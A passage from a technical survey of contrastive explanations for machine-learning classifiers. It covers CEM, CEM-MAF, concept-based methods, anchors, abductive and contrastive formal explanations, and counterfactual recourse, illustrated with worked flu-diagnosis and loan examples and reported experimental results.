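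All of MACEM's pertinent positives kept the class and all of its pertinent negatives changed it, as its acceptance rule guarantees. LIME produces neither, so the team made substitutes by resetting some features to their base values. Between 33% and 96% of the substitute positives kept the class, and between 9% and 49% of the substitute negatives changed it. The comparison of negatives is rather unfair to LIME, because its substitutes remove the evidence for a class, while MACEM searches directly for an example of another class.

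Two further measures concern which features matter most. One compares each method's ranking of the features with a ranking obtained by resetting them to their base values and measuring how the class probability changes. The other counts how many of the method's top features also appear in an ideal explanation. MACEM beat LIME in 19 of 20 comparisons on each measure. However, the tests rely on the same base values as MACEM, so they can't show whether those values were good choices. The ideal explanation was normally a real training example, but the team used MACEM's own explanation instead when it was closer to the base values.

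A finance expert and a neuroscientist who studies smell each also judged 50 randomly chosen explanations without knowing which method produced them. The table shows how many they found reasonable.

| Data and model | MACEM positives | LIME positives | MACEM negatives | LIME negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, tree | 41 | 34 | 39 | 15 |
| Finance, forest | 44 | 27 | 38 | 19 |
| Smell, tree | 43 | 34 | 40 | 18 |
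| Smell, forest | 41 | 32 | 39 | 20 |

CEM's lead is clearer here than with the invoices, although it is based on one person per field. The gap for negatives is large partly because LIME's substitutes were so poor.

### Adding to a colour photograph

Medians don't help much with photographs, because the median colour of a pixel means nothing on its own. Brightening pixels doesn't help either, because the background can be any colour, and moving an object's pixels towards that colour may make the object vanish when the method is supposed to add something. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* and solve it by adding named attributes, such as makeup or high cheekbones.

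Their method, CEM-MAF, is short for CEM with monotonic attribute functions. Each function gᵢ scores an image for one attribute, with a higher score meaning more of it. A generative model, D, turns a list of numbers, z, into a realistic image, and the search changes z instead of the pixels. If z₀ is the list for the original image x₀, the pertinent negative minimises

γ Σᵢ max{gᵢ(x₀) − gᵢ(D(z)), 0} + β‖g(D(z))‖₁ − c · min{max over i ≠ t₀ of Pred(D(z), i) − Pred(D(z), t₀), κ} + η‖x₀ − D(z)‖₂² + ν‖z₀ − z‖₂².

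The first term penalises losing any attribute the original had, and the second keeps the number of attributes small. The third is CEM's loss for changing the class. The last two keep the new image close to the original, both in pixels and in the generative model's internal representation.

CEM-MAF discourages removing attributes only through a penalty, so the search can still remove them. In one example, the classifier labels a woman as a man after CEM-MAF gives her a single hair colour and removes her bangs. Luss and colleagues blame the use of penalties instead of strict constraints, but their settings may also contribute. For faces, they set both γ and β to 100. If the score for bangs falls by 0.5, the γ term rises by 50 and the β term falls by 50, leaving their sum unchanged.

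To find pertinent positives, CEM-MAF divides the image into small regions called superpixels and searches for a small set of them that preserves the image's class when it masks the rest. It penalises any attribute that the masking adds. The result still depends on how the classifier treats masked areas. For faces classified as not smiling, the pertinent positives leave out the mouth, presumably because the classifier already labels a face without a visible mouth as not smiling. Luss and colleagues suggest that a pertinent positive with only two superpixels may reveal a classifier that requires too little evidence. It may also mean that the masked image was nearly in that class to begin with.

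The researchers tested CEM-MAF on photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, on celebrity faces that a network sorts by age, sex and smile, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes. They used 11 of the labelled attributes that come with the face dataset. For the other two datasets, a generative model learned features without labels, and the researchers chose ones they could interpret, such as the size and roundness of a lesion.

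It is not always obvious which direction of change counts as adding a feature. The six lesion examples include one made darker, one made lighter, some made rounder and one made more oval. The results are still easy to read. For example, the network classified one lesion as a melanoma because it was not rounder, and would have called it a harmless mole if it had been. On Fashion-MNIST, the original CEM found no pertinent negative for a pair of trousers, while CEM-MAF turned them into a coat by adding sleeves and fabric.

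The next table gives the average number of superpixels (or pixels, for Fashion-MNIST) in each method's positive explanation and, in brackets, how often those alone were enough to preserve the class. Grad-CAM uses gradients to produce a heat map.

| Images | CEM-MAF | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 25.8 (100%) | 79.3 (98.9%) | 174 (97.4%) |
| Faces | 11.1 (100%) | 66.0 (56.8%) | 32.0 (32.6%) |
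| Clothes | 52.1 (100%) | 236 (95.1%) | 330 (58.0%) |
| Shoes | 38.9 (100%) | 240 (100%) | 210 (78.8%) |

CEM-MAF adds superpixels until the class is right, which guarantees its 100% score, but its explanations are also much smaller. Luss and colleagues admit that the larger areas from LIME and Grad-CAM look better for clothes and shoes, though these areas suggest only that an item is classified as a T-shirt because it looks like one.

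Two hundred people working in information technology then rated explanations of face classifications on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw 24 cases and rated how useful one explanation was and how much a second one added. CEM-MAF scored slightly but significantly higher than Grad-CAM and LIME. Its pertinent negatives accounted for the lead, while its pertinent positives did about as well as Grad-CAM. Only the pertinent negatives were in words, such as "added makeup", so people may have preferred reading a reason to working one out from a picture. The ratings also measure people's sense of understanding the classifier rather than their actual understanding.

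### Concepts in place of pixels

CEM-MAF requires someone to choose the attributes. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead look for concepts inside the network, which are patterns in its internal activations that people can often name, such as "grass". These methods also let the user name the foil or compare with a second real image, but they still need a definition of when a concept is absent.

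*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) avoids the issue by contrasting whole classes. The method trains a linear classifier to separate the activations that support one class from those that support another, then extracts six concepts from the activations on each side and illustrates them with pieces of real images. For Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies, explaining each breed separately gave nearly identical noses, eyes and ears. Contrasting the breeds directly showed that the network associates malamutes with grass and human heads, which have nothing to do with the breed.

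They checked this by pasting a person into 60 images classified as huskies. The average husky score fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and the average malamute score rose from 0.203 to 0.265. A black patch in the same place barely changed either score, so covering part of the picture was not the cause. However, the person came from a malamute image, so the pasted region may have carried other traces of that class. In a broader test, they moved activations from one class towards another. The prediction switched in 79.5% of class pairs for a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, but in 34.3% for an ordinary network of the same design.

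Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid count a concept as absent if a similar image lacks it. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) pairs each teapot with the most similar vase and lists the concepts that only one of them has. The vase is the second real case that Lipton's condition requires. The lists are long, though. The median explanation contains about 17 concepts even when it uses only the most relevant ones, and about 100 when it uses only the least relevant. Part of this difference comes from the grouping, because each group covers a quarter of the total relevance and it takes fewer strong concepts than weak ones to make up a quarter.

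Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, return to zero as the baseline. They divide the predicted class's lead over a chosen foil among ten concepts by tracking how the lead changes as all ten rise from zero to their actual strengths. One concept extracted for beagles favoured the English foxhound, and another that matters a lot for recognising beagles did little to separate the two breeds. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts affected the lead more than removing two random ones. But the shares add up only to the change in the lead from the baseline. If one breed is already ahead when every concept is at zero, that initial lead isn't attributed to any concept.

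Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) provide an even closer parallel to the blank patient in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that keep the class when all other concepts are erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. Their basic algorithm first erases every concept and returns the empty set if the class stays the same.

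They also compared three ways to erase a concept. For images of cars that one network had classified correctly, the same search procedure found an average of about 1,602 sets of concepts per image whose erasure changed the class with one method, 56 with another and 167 with the third. Limits on the search may account for some of these differences. One of the methods rebuilds the network's representation from a few concepts before erasing any. In another network, this rebuilding often changed the prediction even when nothing was erased, so the team dropped the method for that network.

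Canizales and colleagues found that, with a suitable erasure method, ten or fewer explanations covered all the images in most of the groups they studied. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which concepts were relevant, and by its judgments most explanations were at least partly plausible. Some were strange, such as a common explanation for ships that combined boat, wreck and sea with sausage. The method translates each network's activations into those of CLIP, a model that links images to text. The researchers suspect that errors in this translation may account for the difference in plausibility between networks, so the network with the least plausible explanations may not be the worst.

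## What makes a set of features sufficient

A cough can be enough for a diagnosis of flu in three senses, depending on what the patient's other symptoms may be. It can be enough when they are all at their base values, enough for nearly all patients with a cough, or enough whatever the other symptoms are. A yes/no version of the flu classifier separates these senses. Each symptom is now either present (1) or absent (0), and the flu score still exceeds the pneumonia score by

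2 × cough + fever − 3 × sputum − 1.5.

With a cough alone, the flu score is 0.5 above the pneumonia score, while with a fever alone it is 0.5 below. The classifier predicts pneumonia for any patient with sputum, because even with all three symptoms the flu score is 1.5 below the pneumonia score. So it predicts flu exactly when the patient has a cough and no sputum, with or without a fever. The table applies each sense to a patient with a cough, a fever and no sputum.

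| What the other symptoms may be | What is enough for flu |
|---|---|
| Absent, their base value | cough |
| Whatever other patients tend to have | cough, or cough and no sputum, depending on those patients |
| Anything | cough and no sputum |

### When everything else is blank

CEM's pertinent positives are sufficient in the first sense, so the pertinent positive here is the cough. It can't include the lack of sputum, because "absent" is already the base value.

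*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines a closely related concept, the sufficient input subset. This is a minimal set of features that keeps the score for a decision at or above a threshold when a mask replaces all the others. The features in the set keep their full original values, so the method can't return only part of a feature's value. Carter and colleagues prefer to mask each feature with its average rather than with zero, because they found that zeros changed the predictions more.

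Their algorithm starts with the full input and repeatedly masks the feature whose masking lowers the score least, until all the features are masked. Then it restores features in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. For the flu patient, with zeros as the mask and a threshold of just above zero, it masks sputum first (no effect), then fever (the lead falls to 0.5) and finally cough. Restoring cough brings the lead back to 0.5, so cough is the sufficient subset.

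Masking features with their averages can give a different answer. Suppose 40% of the patients in a ward have a cough, 50% have a fever and 60% have sputum. The algorithm then returns both the cough and the lack of sputum, because masking sputum sets its value to 0.6, which the cough can't outweigh.

After finding one subset, the algorithm masks it and looks for another among the remaining features, stopping when those features no longer support the decision. One input can therefore have several separate explanations. If the classifier makes the same decision with every feature masked, the algorithm returns nothing. Carter and colleagues regard this as a default decision, where it is hard to say which part of the input was responsible. CEM has the same difficulty with the blank patient.

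### When the rest varies as it usually does

An explanation that holds only when a patient's other features are blank is little help with other patients who have a cough. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) aim for explanations that people can apply to new cases. They had previously developed LIME and were concerned that its users couldn't tell which other inputs an explanation applied to. An anchor is a rule, such as "the patient has a cough", that almost guarantees the prediction for any input it fits.

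Let f be the classifier, x the input, A a rule that x satisfies, and D a distribution of altered versions of x. An anchor's quality depends on two quantities:

- precision: the probability that f(z) = f(x), for a z drawn from D among the inputs that satisfy A
- coverage: the probability that a z drawn from D satisfies A

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. The method returns the anchor with the largest coverage among those it finds.

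For the flu classifier, suppose that half of all patients have a cough, half have a fever and 30% have sputum, all independently. The rule "cough" has a precision of 70%, because the classifier predicts pneumonia for the 30% of coughing patients who have sputum. Adding "no sputum" raises the precision to 100% and reduces the coverage from 50% to 35%, so the anchor contains both conditions. If only 2% of patients have sputum, "cough" alone has a precision of 98% and becomes the anchor, even though the classifier and the patient are the same.

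The exact precision usually can't be computed, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling. It starts with an empty rule, which fits every input, and tries adding each condition that x satisfies. To limit the number of samples, it compares the candidates with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which spends samples on the ones that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the ten most promising rules, extends each by another condition, and discards any whose coverage is no better than that of the best anchor so far. It accepts an anchor only when its precision is high enough with about 95% confidence. Each explanation in the paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

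As with base values, the choice of D matters a lot. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the anchor's conditions fixed and take the other values from real rows of data. For text, they replace words with similar ones, and for images they paste another picture over everything outside the anchor. In one example, the anchor for "beagle" consisted of parts of the dog, and the network still classified the image as a beagle when the rest of it showed an underwater scene or a human body. This is informative about the network, even though it is not expected to be given such pictures in practice.

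An anchor explains a single prediction, and every prediction has one, because a rule that lists every feature of the input qualifies. Dhurandhar and colleagues instead describe anchors as global rules and object that a dataset may not have any. The objection is fair if it concerns useful anchors, since a rule that lists every feature may fit no other input. Ribeiro and colleagues show a very specific anchor for a man whom a classifier gives a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. It needs conditions on nine of the twelve features because almost any change would reverse the prediction.

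They also tested whether anchors help people predict a model's behaviour. Twenty-six students with some training in machine learning saw explanations and then predicted the model's output for new cases, with the option of answering "I don't know". The table shows the results after a single explanation.

| Task | Correct when answering: anchor | Correct when answering: LIME | Cases answered: anchor | Cases answered: LIME |
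|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100.0% | 68.3% | 43.1% | 89.2% |
| Reoffending | 97.8% | 98.1% | 24.6% | 55.4% |
| Questions about a first image | 93.0% | 57.5% | 31.9% | 71.5% |
| Questions about a second image | 98.9% | 76.3% | 27.3% | 54.2% |

Students with anchors were usually right when they answered, and they were faster, but they answered less often. On the income task, students with LIME predicted roughly 61% of all cases correctly, compared with 43% for students with an anchor, but they also got many more wrong. Anchors are therefore better when a wrong prediction is worse than no prediction. After a second explanation on the same task, accuracy with anchors fell to 87.4%, slightly below LIME's 89.9%.

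### Whatever the other features are

An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the class for every possible combination of the other features' values, and that loses this guarantee if any value is dropped. According to *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026), other researchers call this a "prime implicant explanation" or a "sufficient reason".

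For the flu patient, the cough alone fails this test because the classifier predicts pneumonia for a patient with a cough and sputum. The lack of sputum alone also fails, because the classifier predicts pneumonia for a patient with neither symptom. Together they guarantee a prediction of flu with or without a fever, so the only abductive explanation is "cough present, sputum absent". This explanation needs no base value, and it treats an absent symptom as evidence in the same way as a present one.

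This guarantee can make an explanation too long to be useful. For the refused loan applicant, a higher income or a lower debt could lead to approval, and fewer missed payments could lead to a referral. Changing any of these three features could change the decision, so all three have to stay fixed, and her only abductive explanation is her entire application. By contrast, her pertinent positive, with zeros as base values, contained only missed payments.

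Some of the combinations that an abductive explanation has to rule out may also never occur. If no patient ever had both a cough and sputum, the cough alone would guarantee flu in practice. Ignatiev and his co-authors mention extensions that build such background knowledge into the definition, but someone has to supply it.

A formal contrastive explanation, the counterpart of an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of features that can change the class when only those features vary. The flu patient has two, {cough} and {sputum}, because losing the cough or gaining sputum would each change the diagnosis to pneumonia. CEM's search for pertinent negatives can find only {sputum}, because it can only add symptoms and the patient already has a cough. CEM would therefore give a correct but incomplete account of what would have made the classifier predict pneumonia.

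*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that the definition is easy to adapt to a chosen foil by requiring the features to be able to produce that class. For the loan applicant, {income} and {debt} are then the contrastive explanations for approval, and {missed payments} is the only one for referral.

### How the two formal explanations determine each other

The flu patient's abductive explanation contains one feature from each of her contrastive explanations. This is an instance of a general result that Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *From contrastive to abductive explanations and back again* (2020). A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would break this property. For any prediction, the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive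 explanations, and vice versa.

To prove the first half, consider a set of fixed features that shares no member with some contrastive explanation. Every feature in that explanation is then free to vary, and changing them together can change the class, so the fixed features are not sufficient. Conversely, if the fixed features are not sufficient, some change to the free features alters the class, so the free features must include a whole contrastive explanation. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The proof of the other half works the same way.

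Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, give an example with two contrastive and two abductive explanations. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a word letter by letter and accepts or rejects it. Theirs rejects "accc" but accepts "bccc" and "abcd", so one contrastive explanation is the first letter, and the other is the second and fourth letters together. A set that includes at least one letter from each must contain the first letter and either the second or the fourth. These two combinations are the abductive explanations, because the machine rejects every four-letter word that starts with "ac" and every one that starts with "a" and ends with "c".

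When there are several abductive explanations, Cuartas Granada and colleagues suggest scoring each feature by the share of explanations that contain it. Here the first letter scores 100%, the second and fourth 50% each, and the third zero. This avoids an arbitrary choice between explanations, but the scores no longer show which letters are sufficient together.

The duality comes from older work by Raymond Reiter. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), an earlier version of the 2020 paper, proves it by translating explanations into logic. The statements "she has a cough", "she has a fever", "she has no sputum" and "the classifier does not predict flu" cannot all be true. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of the symptom statements that still contradicts the last statement, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of them whose removal resolves the contradiction.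 Researchers had already written fast programs to find both kinds of set, so explanation methods could reuse them.

A feature therefore appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive one (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). The patient's fever appears in neither kind, so it is irrelevant to her diagnosis in both senses. Another version of the duality, closer to anchors, covers sets that preserve the class only with a certain probability. In *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021), their counterparts are sets of features that, when changed, alter the class with more than a given probability.

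### Necessary features

Dhurandhar and colleagues claim that pertinent positives are necessary as well as sufficient. The fever in the earlier version of the flu example cast doubt on this claim, and a simpler classifier shows that the penalty settings do not cause the problem.

Suppose a lender accepts anyone who has a guarantor or owns a house, and looks at nothing else. One applicant has both. If the base value for each feature is "no", the guarantor alone is enough to get her accepted, and so is the house. Each is therefore a pertinent positive. Neither is necessary, because she would still be accepted if she lost one and kept the other.

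She has no pertinent negative either, because she already has both features and nothing can be added to change the decision. The same happens with any classifier in which additions only help the predicted class, so how often CEM can find both kinds of explanation depends heavily on the classifier.

Each part of an exact pertinent positive is necessary in a weaker sense. The set contains nothing superfluous, so removing any part would make it insufficient when everything else is blank. This is what "minimally sufficient" means, and it may be all that Dhurandhar and colleagues intended. But a reader who learns that the guarantor was necessary will wrongly conclude that the applicant can't do without one.

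The formal definitions distinguish sufficiency from necessity. The applicant has two abductive explanations, {guarantor} and {house}, and one contrastive explanation, {guarantor, house}, because she would have to lose both to be refused. A feature is necessary if changing it alone can change the class. By the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations, such a feature belongs to every abductive explanation. The flu patient's cough and lack of sputum are both necessary in this sense, but the applicant has no necessary feature.

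Pertinent negatives need the same care. If sputum and chills together would change a flu diagnosis but neither would do so alone, then at least one of them must be absent for the diagnosis to be flu, but it doesn't have to be sputum.

Sufficient input subsets work well for the lender example, because the algorithm finds the guarantor, masks it and then finds the house. They work less well when explanations overlap. If another lender requires any two of three documents and an applicant has all three, every pair is sufficient. The algorithm returns one pair and stops, because the third document is not enough by itself, so the applicant never learns that it mattered.

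### What each kind costs

Checking whether a given set is sufficient at base values takes one query to the classifier. Finding such a set is harder, because an input with p features has 2ᵖ subsets. Carter and colleagues' backward search avoids trying them all and needs p + (p − 1) + … + 1 queries for its first subset. For a 784-pixel digit, this is 307,720 queries, although a graphics processor can run many at once. The search guarantees that no single feature can be removed from the subset without making it insufficient, but a smaller sufficient subset may exist. CEM's search takes up to 9,000 rounds and has no such guarantee.

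If features must keep their original values, the smallest pertinent positive of a simple model can be found exactly. Artelt and Hammer do this for a linear classifier by sorting the features by contribution, which is weight times value, and adding the largest contributions until the total is large enough to give the predicted class. For the flu patient, the total has to exceed 1.5. The cough contributes 2, the fever 1 and the sputum 0, so the cough alone is enough. The method also works for Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier in which each feature contributes separately.

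When features may take other values, Artelt and Hammer use their two-phase algorithm. For linear classifiers and some models that compare an input with stored prototypes, each phase is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. For quadratic classifiers, the problems are NP-hard in general, meaning that every known exact method can take exponential time, so they use an approximate solver.

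Artelt and Hammer's linear program, as printed, lacks a constraint that keeps each kept feature between zero and its original value. In the continuous version of the flu example, it would return a sputum of −0.6 instead of a cough of 0.9, because sputum has the largest weight and so needs the smallest amount. With two classes, the first phase would select the feature with the largest weight for every input in a class, regardless of the input's values. Limits on the allowed range solve this, and they mention that users can add them.

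The gap may explain one of Artelt and Hammer's results. With logistic regression, the pertinent positive kept a single feature on all four datasets, and the pertinent negative changed that same feature. They describe the overlap between the two explanations as relatively small, but for logistic regression it was complete.

Abductive explanations take more computation because even checking one means proving that every possible input with those feature values gets the same prediction. For neural networks, this check is NP-hard. A program can find an abductive explanation with one check per feature. It starts with every feature fixed and tries to free each in turn, leaving it free if the features that remain fixed still guarantee the prediction. The result depends on the order in which the program tries the features. For the applicant with a guarantor and a house, it keeps whichever of the two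 it tries to free last.

Finding the smallest abductive explanation is even harder. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) that for general networks the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, a level above NP-hard. For each candidate set, the search has to check that no combination of values for the remaining features changes the prediction. In the worst case, this takes exponentially many checks, each NP-hard.

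The duality lets a program avoid some of this work by collecting the contrastive explanations and then finding the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each. This step is also NP-hard, but according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), modern solvers can handle it in practice, and it is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly. Contrastive explanations are easier to compute because each needs only one example in which the class changes, whereas an abductive explanation needs a proof that no such example exists.

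### What solvers can certify

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva timed abductive and contrastive explanations on a laptop, using 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets with an average of 27 features. For the first set of models, tree ensembles with 50 trees per class, abductive explanations took 1.5 seconds on average and contrastive ones took 0.8 seconds. Every run finished within the five-minute limit. These explanations cover all possible inputs.

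The neural networks in the same tests were tiny, with 273 to 1,121 parameters. For each prediction, Ignatiev and colleagues computed a contrastive explanation and then an abductive explanation of the changed input. The two together took 0.31 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most. Image classifiers are usually far larger, so we can infer little from these times about how long it would take to explain their predictions.

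Abductive explanations can be too long to be useful even at this size. Those for the networks contained an average of 19.7 features, compared with 9.0 for the tree ensembles. The difference probably arises because a tree's output stops changing once a feature passes the last threshold, while a network's score can keep changing as the feature becomes more extreme. Contrastive explanations contained only about two features for both kinds of model. A person could act on two features, but a list of twenty is not much more useful than the full application form.

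Refaeli and colleagues look for the smallest explanations by restricting the model instead. They start with neural additive models, whose score is the sum of the outputs of small networks that each take one feature as input. This lets them calculate separately the most that each feature could lower the score. In the flu example, losing the cough would lower flu's score by 2 points, losing the fever by 1 and gaining sputum by 3. Flu leads by 1.5, so only the fever can vary without risking a change in the prediction. Earlier work had used this structure to find the smallest explanation with a number of checks proportional to the number of features.

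The shortcut fails when features interact, because the loss from freeing two features is no longer the sum of the separate losses. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem can become as hard as it is for general networks, even if each small network takes only a fixed number of features as input. To avoid this, they propose either training models in which the interacting features form small, separate groups, or requiring a stronger guarantee that treats each small network as if it had its own copy of every feature.

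In one example of the stronger guarantee, two networks share one free feature. If it is 0, the networks give −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they give 3 and −2, so the total is always 1 and the class doesn't change. The stronger guarantee gives each network its own copy of the feature, so both could give −2 at once, for a total of −4, and the method would reject a sufficient explanation. This guarantee is quicker to check but can make explanations longer than necessary.

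One study tested models with interactions between pairs of features on nine datasets. On HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications, the models with small groups of features gave explanations that contained 21.1% of the features on average and took 710 seconds. The usual method, which frees one feature at a time, kept 55.2% and took 2,991 seconds. On California house prices, the usual method took 10 seconds rather than 50, and its explanations were only slightly longer.

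All of these figures are for explanations that guarantee the class only for inputs within a distance of 0.1 from the original, so they are not comparable with those for tree ensembles. A guarantee over such a small region can be almost uninformative. For breast cancer diagnoses, the smallest explanations contained 1.6% of the features on average. If the dataset is the usual one with 30 features, that is about half a feature per patient, so at least half of the explanations must contain no features. For those patients, no change within the permitted distance would alter the diagnosis, and the explanation gives no reason for the diagnosis.

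## Contrastive explanations, counterfactuals and advice to the person affected

A refused loan applicant usually wants to know how to get the loan. In the lender's example, the applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 30 and three missed payments, and could get the loan with an income just over 55 or a debt just under 15. With zeros as base values, CEM can find only the higher income, because a pertinent negative can only add to the input. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that gets a different class. It can add to the original input, remove from it or do both, so either change would qualify.

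### One search with different rules

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling a refused applicant, for example, that she earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such a statement for an input x, they look for the changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

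where f is the model's score, y′ is the score the person wants, and d measures distance. In practice, the program minimises the expression over x′, increases the weight λ, and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. CEM's objective has a similar structure, but here the applicant can choose the foil by setting y′.

Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between people's values for that feature and the feature's median. Dividing by it puts income and missed payments on a common scale. Like CEM's L1 penalty, the sum of absolute values favours changes to only a few features.

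Suppose the deviation is 10 for income and 5 for debt. Raising the applicant's income by 15 is a distance of 1.5 and cutting her debt by 15 is a distance of 3, so the explanation mentions income. If another lender used the same classifier but its customers' deviations were 5 for income and 10 for debt, the explanation would mention debt. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that this kind of scaling is somewhat arbitrary for the applicant, because how much other people's data varies has little to do with how hard a change would be for her.

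A badly chosen distance can also give absurd answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. For one strong student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, unscaled squared distance gave a grade average of −1.6. Grade averages have a much smaller range than exam scores, so even large changes to them added little to the distance. Scaling by the standard deviations instead gave a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

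The mathematics used to find counterfactuals also produces adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues discuss an attack that finds the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class, and they describe the result as a counterfactual "by a different name". In practice, they say, standard attacks tend to change many features slightly, while an explanation should change few. They add that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images.

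An example is adversarial, though, because the classifier gets it wrong. If a few specks make a network read a handwritten 3 as a 5 while people still see a 3, the network has made an error. But if an added stroke turns the 3 into a real 5, the network is right to change its answer. The optimisation can't separate these cases because nothing in it represents the correct answer. CEM's autoencoder only checks whether the result looks like a digit.

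Loans are harder still, because nobody can tell the correct decision by looking at an application. If an applicant borrows money from a relative and deposits it in her account the day before she applies, her balance is higher but she is no more likely to repay. She would call this recourse, meaning an action that gets her a different decision, while the lender would call it gaming the system. For the lender's model, the new application is much like an adversarial example.

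### Descriptions that mix up the terms

Published descriptions often confuse these ideas. In CEM, pertinent negatives are features whose addition would change the prediction. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide to CEM, *Contrastive Explanation Method*, defined them in its April 2026 version as features whose removal would change it. The guide's loan example gives the removal of late payments as a pertinent negative and £5,000 of extra income as a pertinent positive. But extra income that would reverse a refusal is a pertinent negative, and late payments already on record that are enough for the refusal are a pertinent positive.

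The guide defines pertinent positives roughly correctly, as features that must be present to keep the prediction, but its examples contradict this definition. One example is advice to job candidates to acquire their pertinent positives. For the refused loan applicant, whose pertinent positives are her missed payments, this would mean acquiring something she already has.

*Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (Artelt, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) reports that some authors call a counterfactual a "pertinent positive", but the paper itself treats it as the pertinent negative a few paragraphs later. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) deliberately uses "contrastive explanation" for what Wachter and colleagues call a counterfactual, because "counterfactual" has a different meaning in causal statistics. This usage excludes CEM's pertinent positives. Because the names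 are unreliable, anyone comparing two methods has to check which changes each one allows.

### From a changed prediction to advice

A counterfactual is a statement about a model. To turn it into advice, the lender has to assume four more things:

1. The applicant can change the feature.
2. Changing it leaves her other features as the explanation assumes.
3. The lender will still be using the same model when she applies again.
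4. The explanation she receives fairly represents the many that were available.

All four can fail, and researchers have proposed remedies for each.

### What a person can change

Barocas and colleagues point out that a person told to increase their income could find a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours, and that these actions take different amounts of time. In one of their examples, an applicant could qualify for a loan with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she might as well stay in her job and wait. If she needs the loan now and has a better-paid job lined up, income is the more useful feature to mention. The lender usually doesn't know which situation she is in.

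Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job and turns down those with five or more. An applicant who followed advice to stay longer could reach five years and be turned down. Developers can prevent this by requiring the score to move in only one direction as a feature increases, but not every model has this constraint.

To avoid impossible advice, the developer usually marks features such as age or race as fixed, and the search looks for the smallest change to the others that would reverse the decision. This works, but it can hide the reason for a decision. If race contributed to a refusal but is marked as fixed, the explanation will list only things within the applicant's control, and she may conclude that the refusal was her own doing.

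Wachter and colleagues let race vary when they generated counterfactuals for the law school network. Every counterfactual for a black student changed the student's race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. They add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. A lender that wants to give advice should therefore fix race in the search, while an auditor looking for discrimination should let it vary.

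### Side effects

People rarely change one feature at a time. A loan applicant who takes a better-paid job also resets her length of employment. If the explanation mentioned only income, she may not know that the lender considers both.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, work through a case with numbers. A lender approves a loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance

reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. Holding the other feature fixed, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary. A raise to $85,000 would then add $3,000 to her balance, and her total would be 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. The ordinary counterfactual asks for a raise two and a half times as large as she needs.

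Advice can also fail because following it has side effects. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who learn that their rice would yield more at a higher altitude. Higher land is colder, by about 1°C for every 100 metres in their example, so moving the field could leave the predicted yield unchanged.

They prove that, in general, changing only the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the counterfactual situation only if those features don't affect any others. The advice may still work when this condition fails. For example, a raise to $100,000 would put the applicant well above the threshold for her loan.

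Their alternative is to search for the least demanding set of actions after accounting for side effects. This requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. The method first uses the applicant's data to work out what the equations don't explain about her. 30% of her salary is $22,500, so the other $2,500 of her balance must come from elsewhere. The method then sets her salary to a new value, recalculates her balance as 30% of that salary plus the $2,500, and checks the lender's decision.

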